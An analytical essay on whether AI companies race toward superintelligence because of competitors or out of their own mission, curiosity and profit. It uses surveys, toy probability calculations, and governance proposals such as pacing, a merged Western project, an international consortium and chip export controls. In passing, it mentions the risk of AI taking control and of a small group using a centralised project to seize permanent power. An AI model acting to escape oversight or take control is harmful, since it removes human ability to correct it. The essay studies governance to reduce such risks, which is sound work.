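Jacob Coxon's resignation, four days before Amodei's essay, gave sceptics a strong witness. Coxon specialised in the initial training of new models and had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving super intelligence". He probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving, which makes him credible. But he was describing how the companies behave, and a company racing only out of fear of its rivals would look much the same to its staff.

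Derek Thompson wrote the same week that AI leaders warn the technology might destroy the world, and then most of them build something more powerful and announce, almost bragging, that progress is accelerating. The LessWrong author rahulxyz traces the pattern back to 2023, when the heads of the leading companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction. In the author's view, they have since done approximately nothing to slow down, so people should ignore whatever they say about risk.

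The post also mentions a podcast in which Amodei said that companies shouldn't try to build models far bigger than anyone else's. Some readers of the forum were confused when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, because it seemed to outperform OpenAI's best model. Two years later, Anthropic was in the lead. Amodei's explanation is that a leading company has more influence over how others behave. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that a company can exert some of this influence from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this admission to argue that if Anthropic could improve standards from second place, racing to superintelligence to improve them isn't worth it, because it draws others into the race too.

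This is a good objection to Amodei's strategy, and it also raises doubts about his motives. A company that went fast only to keep its influence could choose to stay a month or two behind the leader. Anthropic might reply that customers and researchers prefer the leader, so a company that settled for second place would soon fall further behind. If so, its speed would still be a result of competition.

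Other sceptics accept that the leaders are worried but think they care more about money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, in the largest public offering on record. Altman, however, ruled out a share sale in 2026, saying that OpenAI had too much safety work to do. Neither decision is strong evidence of whether the company would slow down if its rivals did. Anthropic needs money for chips to keep up with its rivals, but it would also need chips to build AGI quickly if it had no rivals.

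Karpf also distrusts the embedded evaluators. He expects them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, because they would work beside its staff and study the same models for perhaps a fifth of the pay. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, and argues that such monitoring works only when a government requires it and can punish offenders. If he is right, outsiders will have trouble telling whether a developer that announces a slowdown has actually slowed down.

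The leaders also had practical reasons to support a slowdown. Their statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were looking for ways to crack down on the industry. Ben Thompson (2026) writes in *Frontier Overhangs* that pacing may be sincere but would also be strategically useful, giving developers time to reduce the overhangs created by their models' rapid advance. Albergotti likewise sees the issue as mainly one of business models. These arguments make the calls for restraint look less noble, but they do not support the view that developers would race without rivals, because if slowing down is good for business, a lone developer interested in money would probably slow down.

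### The rivals never left

One reply to the sceptics is that no developer has yet had the chance to prove it would slow down. Amodei, Altman and others said they would slow down together under enforceable rules, and no such rules exist. Until they do, a developer will keep going fast whether it is telling the truth about its rivals or using them as an excuse.

We learn little about a developer's motives from seeing it race while a rival is close behind, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the developer hurries only because of competition and that it wants speed anyway. With a competitor three months behind, the first kind of developer might keep going at full speed 95% of the time, and the second kind 99% of the time. If we then see the developer race, the chance that it hurries only because of competition falls from 50% to 49%.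 Now suppose instead that the developer has a secure lead of a year, and the figures are 30% and 90%. If it still goes at full speed, the chance falls from 50% to 25%. If it waits, the chance rises to 87.5%.

The sceptics have a weaker case when they question the leaders' sincerity. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that several leaders voiced these fears before they had companies to promote. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, took part in a 62-page debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped organisations working on AI could cooperate, including those that joined in once they saw how powerful it was.

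That year Amodei also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley presented a plan to avoid an arms race by building a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one person's memory of an old dispute, but it suggests that Amodei wanted a joint slowdown, or at least joint rules, when he had no company of his own to protect. It also suggests that Brockman, OpenAI's president, cared about winning when OpenAI was small and had little to lose.

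Alexander's evidence is a good rebuttal to people who think the warnings are a marketing trick, but it doesn't show how fast Amodei would go without competitors. A founder can fear AGI, say so for thirteen years and still want very much to build it. Hinton was sincerely worried in 2015 and kept working because he found discovery too sweet to give up.

### The pace that AI researchers prefer

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic about humanity's future. It asked them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

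| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The assumption removes any fear of falling behind. Even so, slightly more researchers wanted faster progress (38%) than slower (35%), and about two-thirds wanted progress to continue at its pace at the time or faster. If the people running AI companies had the same preferences, many of them would hurry even without rivals.

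But "current speed" meant the speed in 2023, and progress has since sped up a great deal. Someone who wanted AI to go somewhat faster then might find today's pace alarming. Most respondents in these surveys are academics, who neither own shares in AI companies nor control their computing. The question was also about what would be good for humanity, so the answers are some evidence about the mission motive but not about curiosity or ambition.

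AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers found more worry than those answers might suggest. According to Alexander, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. By the earlier arithmetic, a 10% risk justifies a year's delay if the delay removes at least 7.5% of that risk. Researchers who see that much risk and still prefer fast progress may doubt that extra time would make AI safer, or they may want more safety research without slowing capabilities work, which is roughly what most developers say they are doing.

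### Observations that would separate the explanations

On 12 September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were just an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or an election-season trick. His test is too strict, because a company that races only out of fear of its rivals would fail it.

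Passing the test would still be informative. A developer that slows down alone, at a real sacrifice, shows that its caution is stronger than its wish to build quickly, and it would presumably go even slower without rivals. But the sacrifice has to be visible. Anthropic's six-week delay coincided with a rise in its share price, and we know of no customers it has lost so far. If the company extends the delay while a competitor overtakes it and customers leave, that will be much stronger evidence than anything Amodei has written.

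Amodei proposes that developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one. He wants a wait of 60 to 90 days if it applies to everyone, but only 14 days if Anthropic does it alone. If he is right about his own motives, the difference of 46 to 76 days per model is due to rivals. This allows a more precise test, because if a law ever binds everyone, we can see whether Anthropic supports the full 90 days or decides that 14 are enough.

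We can separately test the claim that competition with China keeps American developers from slowing down. Amodei said at Davos that he and Hassabis could work things out if the United States denied China chips. Suppose export controls widened the American lead to 18 months. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then agreed to slow down, China was the obstacle. If they carried on as before, either competition with one another was enough to keep them racing or they had wanted to go fast all along. To tell which, we would have to see what they did once American rules bound them all equally.

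The most telling evidence would be a developer far ahead of everyone using its lead to wait, but this evidence might come too late to be much use. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a fallback plan in case the world can't agree on a global pause. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted. They would save the pause for the end, as in Bostrom's plan for a lone developer, so a careful developer would go as fast as a reckless one until the last few months.

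An easier test, available now, is for each developer to state publicly how much of its computing it would put into capabilities work, and how long it would wait between models, if named rivals accepted the same limits and auditors checked. If the rivals refused, the developer could go on as before, so one that hurries only because of the others has little reason not to make the offer, apart from antitrust law. The government could remove that obstacle by collecting the offers itself. A developer that wants speed for its own sake would risk having to slow down if the others accepted.

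## What would change if all competition were removed

Developers that accepted a common speed limit would still compete to finish first. Removing competitors would change more than a speed limit would, but how much depends on which competitors are removed. The table gives rough judgements for one large American developer that keeps its staff, computers and shareholders. Mission, curiosity, ambition and profit remain as motives in every row, so the last column gives only the strongest reason to hurry.

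| Rivals removed | Research | Spending | Releases | Safety testing | Strongest remaining reason to hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign only | Almost as fast | Almost the same | The same | The same | Three American competitors |
| Domestic only | Somewhat slower | Lower, with less need to outbid others for customers and staff | Less frequent | Longer, while the lead over China lasts | Fear of an authoritarian AGI |
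| All existing rivals, though new ones could enter | Slower, but fast enough to stay ahead | Lower, but enough to discourage challengers | Minor models skipped | Months for each model | Fear of a new company |
| All existing and potential rivals | Perhaps half the present pace | Much lower, unless the owners are impatient | When a model is useful or profitable | As long as the owners like | Belief in AGI's benefits, or impatient investors |

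Safety testing is cheap compared with training, so a company that cuts it short is mainly saving time, not money. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing whether such a model could do things like hack infrastructure might cost $25 million, at most a thousandth as much. A developer with no competitors would have plenty of time for this testing.

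But removing competitors would also remove some scrutiny of AI systems. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, and to publish safety research to look responsible. A lone developer could test a model for a year and still miss a fault that a competitor would have been eager to find.

### Why removing some rivals may do little

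Suppose, with invented numbers, that research now runs at a pace of 100, and that it would run at 95 without foreign rivals, 90 without domestic rivals, and 50 without either. If AGI is four years away at the present pace, removing foreign rivals would delay it by about two and a half months, removing domestic rivals by just over five months, and removing both by four years.

The company's pace is overdetermined, because either group of rivals is enough to keep it near full speed. Removing one group would barely slow the company, but removing both would halve its pace. Mission, curiosity, ambition and ordinary profit would sustain the remaining half. That figure is a guess, but it lies between two earlier estimates, the 65% to 80% suggested by research on biologists and the 25% to 40% implied by Hassabis's remarks about a CERN-like laboratory.

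If China stopped developing AI and the American companies slowed down by only 5%, that would not prove that competition is unimportant, though many people would conclude that it had been an excuse all along. The slowdown would be 5% under both the earlier set of numbers and a set of 100, 95, 90 and 85, and competition really would be unimportant only in the second case. The two sets differ only when both groups of rivals are gone.

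For the same reason, there may be no single answer to how much of the haste is due to China. In the first example, removing foreign rivals slows the pace by 5 points if domestic rivals remain, and by 40 if they are already gone.

The remaining 50 might also have more than one sufficient cause. If the founders' belief in AGI and the investors' wish for profit would each sustain it alone, replacing a visionary chief executive with one who cared only about money would change very little.

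### "Someone else will build it"

Many developers who worry about safety say that stopping would achieve nothing, because someone else would build the same dangerous AI. *A frontier AI company should shut down* disputes this even for today's crowded industry. Its author wants any one of the leading companies to close and announce that it did so for fear of causing human extinction. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could hardly do that without governments noticing. The author admits that the other companies would probably not follow. One reader replied that the plan would work only for OpenAI or Anthropic, since people would assume that any other company had run out of money.

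While rivals exist, though, the excuse can be sound. Suppose a company's staff believe that their own AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, that a rival's would have a 20% chance, and that the rival has a 30% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 13%. A year of extra safety work would cut the risk from their own AGI to 7%, but it would also raise the rival's chance of finishing first to 60%. The overall risk would then rise to 14.8%, so they should not take the extra year. Without the rival, the same year of work would cut the risk from 10% to 7%. That 3-point cut is four times the 0.75-point cut that would justify a year's delay even if AGI prevented every death.

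Without any competition, people who sincerely believed that rivals forced them to build AGI quickly would have to change their minds, and those who used rivals as an excuse would need a different one. Staff at several companies now stay partly because they think their employer is more careful than the others. Without rivals to compare it with, they would have to decide whether the work itself was justified. Politicians could no longer object that a moratorium would end their country's lead. A lone developer would also lose some loopholes that depend on having rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

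A lone developer could still argue that people die while AGI is delayed, and critics would find it harder to put pressure on the company. A government that wanted advanced AI would have only one supplier. Forethought adds that fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Employees could also no longer threaten to take their skills to a rival. In 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees helped to bring Altman back by threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Staff who wanted a lone developer to slow down could not make that threat, though they could still refuse to work on the next model.

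### Who would be left

A developer could end up without competitors by winning the race, merging with them or being chosen by a government. The winner of a race would probably be a company that had put speed first for years, with a leader who believed in AGI and staff who had joined to build it. These people would not become cautious merely because their last competitor had closed.

Even without a race, the person who starts an AGI project is likely to be unusually optimistic. Suppose ten people could each found the only AGI company, and their estimates of the risk follow a bell curve with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the most optimistic of them goes first, that person will on average put the risk at about 2%. Suppose also that a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk. The typical candidate would expect that year to cut the risk by one percentage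 point and would think it worthwhile, but the founder would expect a cut of only 0.2 points and would go ahead without waiting.

Some leaders of AI companies are more cautious than this. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Hassabis's answer at Davos when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company agreed to one: "I think so." If he ran the only AGI project, it might go far more slowly than it would under someone else. Today, a cautious leader has less influence on the pace because competitors can go ahead without him.

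A government could pick a careful organisation as the lone developer, but it might not want to. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the Trump administration has pursued global dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. An administration with those priorities would probably choose a developer that wanted to move fast. Hastings-Woodhouse also expects any lone developer to favour employees with less cautious views of the danger, unless it has strong safeguards to prevent this.

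### Keeping newcomers out

The high cost of training does not guarantee a monopoly. Forethought observes that a second company has a reason to enter if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it. If development costs $75 billion and AGI brings in $200 billion, two companies could split the revenue evenly and each make a profit of $25 billion.

The cost of reaching any given level of capability also falls as methods and chips improve. If it halved every year, a model that costs $50 billion to develop today would cost about $1.6 billion in five years and about $50 million in ten. If a lone developer went slowly, more and more people would therefore be able to catch up with it. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes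 in 37 countries.

So restrictions have to keep newcomers out and become stricter over time. One option is an outright ban. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* describes a proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would have exclusive rights to high-risk AI development. Another is to control chips. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US president might be able to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industrial supplies, to reserve the necessary computing for a single project. It is doubtful whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

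### Believers and money

Some people argued online in 2023 that believers in AGI, rather than money or geopolitics, were driving most of the work on it. On this view, believers had founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic before talk of AGI was respectable, when they could have made money more easily doing something else. If all three companies closed, there might be nobody to replace them. Ordinary businesses would keep making language models larger, but would reach AGI only by a roundabout route, perhaps decades later.

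Critics replied that inventions rarely depend on one group of people. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone with the patent office on the same day. The critics argued that powerful chips had made modern AI possible, and that as long as companies kept making more of them, somebody would use them. Staff from the closed companies could also start new ones. Defenders of the argument answered that AGI was more like the Manhattan Project than the telephone, because it needed talented researchers, a leader with a vision and billions of dollars in the same place, and those rarely come together by chance.

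The argument fits the early 2010s, when hardly anyone would invest in DeepMind. If a few dozen people had chosen other careers in 2010, AGI research might well have started years later.

The argument is much less convincing today because it assumed that large language models were not a route to AGI, and so that companies which merely scaled them up were mostly harmless. With further training, those models now help to build their successors. The doubts about one of the smaller companies, Inflection, were justified. It had promised to train models 100 times larger than GPT-4, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. xAI, however, became a leading developer within a few years, and Moonshot's best public model is about three months behind Anthropic's. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic closed tomorrow, their chips would still exist, thousands of experienced researchers would be looking for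 work, and investors would know how much an AI company can be worth. The interruption would probably last a year or two rather than decades.

Believers may still affect the pace, because they decide how much of a company's computing goes into research instead of serving customers. They would keep their jobs if all competition were removed. A believer who controlled the profits of the world's only AI company could spend thousands of times as much as DeepMind did in its early years.

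### One Western project

Forethought's 2024 note considers merging all Western AGI development, most of which is American, into a single project. This would remove the domestic rivals but leave China as a competitor. Some domestic competition might also remain, because teams inside the project could race each other.

A merger could make research faster. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a developer with about 3.5 times as much computing power as another does research roughly 1.9 times as fast. If the same relation holds more generally, three equal companies that pooled their research computing would move about 1.75 times as fast as each did alone. They could put two-thirds of the combined computing into safety and still go as fast as before. To slow to half their original speed, they would have to cut research computing to less than a tenth of the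 combined total. Pooling the methods they now keep secret from each other would speed them up further.

Forethought also lists reasons a merged project might be slower, such as bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas. A larger lead over China would allow more time for a pause, but China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. It would also be politically harder to stop a project that politicians had set up to beat China, however far ahead it was.

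To use its extra time for caution, such a project would need rules that stopped work unless somebody showed it was safe to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a merger is a good idea but describes what those rules might look like. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject each major step. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low, before training a model, after its initial training, before using it internally and before giving it any new access. The board could let the project continue only by a supermajority. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but a longer halt would need approval from more senior people.

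These rules would probably slow the project a great deal. Hastings-Woodhouse expects pauses because it may become possible to train very advanced models before anyone can make a watertight safety case for them. A lone project could keep to that standard, which a developer with competitors would be tempted to lower. But Forethought asks what would make a centralised project respect its checks and balances once it had enormous power. Forethought guesses, with little confidence, that a merger would do more harm than good, because a small group could use the project to take permanent control.

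One of Forethought's suggestions would limit that power. The central project would do only the initial training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Those companies would still compete for customers, so products might reach the public quickly, but their competition would put less pressure on the central project to train the next model.

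### A CERN for AI

According to the GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017, and people still disagree about what it should do. Some versions would not reduce rivalry. The one in *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, would give American developers another rival, because it is meant to help Europe compete in a market that has become too expensive for any single European government or company.

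In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a plan for companies and countries to cooperate, which is meant to make caution easier. They would first work together on secure chips and data centres, then on safety research, and finally pool their resources to develop AI well beyond human ability. Their project would eventually be so far ahead that they could take their time when safety required it. However, Brundage expects progress to speed up in the last stage, as computing power moves from safety research to capabilities. The plan would therefore change the order of the work more than its speed, and AGI might not arrive much later than it otherwise would.

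Brundage also wants the public and governments to help decide how much risk to accept. He gives the example of accepting a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability. That limit is ten thousand times stricter than the 1% risk at which someone motivated by the mission might reasonably hurry. If the project adopted a similar limit, its speed would depend far more on the limit than on anyone's motives.

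A more detailed plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), takes its structure from Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that refused to stop it would lose access to AI-related trade. The plan aims for at least a temporary monopoly, so that the project could slow down or pause when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. But to get far enough ahead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Its author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over the final stage.

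The United States would have 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The examples of major decisions do not include starting the next training run, so unless the members added it, the US government could set the pace of research by itself. The leaders of the other founding countries would have switches that could shut down the data centres, but they might hesitate to take such a drastic step just because research was going too fast.

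Making each large training run a major decision would give the cautious members more influence, but a member with a secret AI project could then delay the others while it caught up. Brundage foresees this problem and suggests leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake in the outcome. Inspectors would have to look for secret projects in any case. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for first setting up an inspection agency like the one that monitors nuclear programmes, and supports joint development only with a credible pause.

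### Chip export controls

Export controls on advanced chips make it harder for China to catch up, which gives American developers more time. They come closest to removing only foreign competitors, which slowed research by just 5% in the invented example.

Parrack thinks the United States could easily slow down without falling behind China, because it has about nine times as much AI computing. Some of that advantage would remain even if China pooled all its computing and the American companies did not. If four equal companies shared the American total, each would have 2.25 times as much as China. By Parrack's relation between computing and speed, each would do research about 1.5 times as fast as China, so each could slow down by a third and still keep up.

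But none of them would want to do so alone, because the other three would overtake it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the government would want to use its lead that way. They add that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that even the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

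Export controls would lead to more caution only if the United States also limited its own developers. Dean and Larsen propose an audited cap of 15% on the share of computing used for capabilities work. For a company that now uses 66%, Parrack's relation implies that research would slow to a little under half its present speed. Dean and Larsen estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use it to agree on longer-lasting rules.

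Slowing down might delay the companies less than these figures suggest. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. If a steadier pace avoided two lost months a year, a company could work at 83% of full speed and get as much done as it would at full speed with those interruptions.

The companies would also need to use some of the time to protect their models from theft. Parrack warns that China could wipe out much of the American lead overnight by stealing a model or the methods behind it, and that the companies are not on track to stop a determined government. If China did this after the companies had slowed down, they would again have a close foreign rival, and the public would have good reason to believe them when they said they had to hurry.
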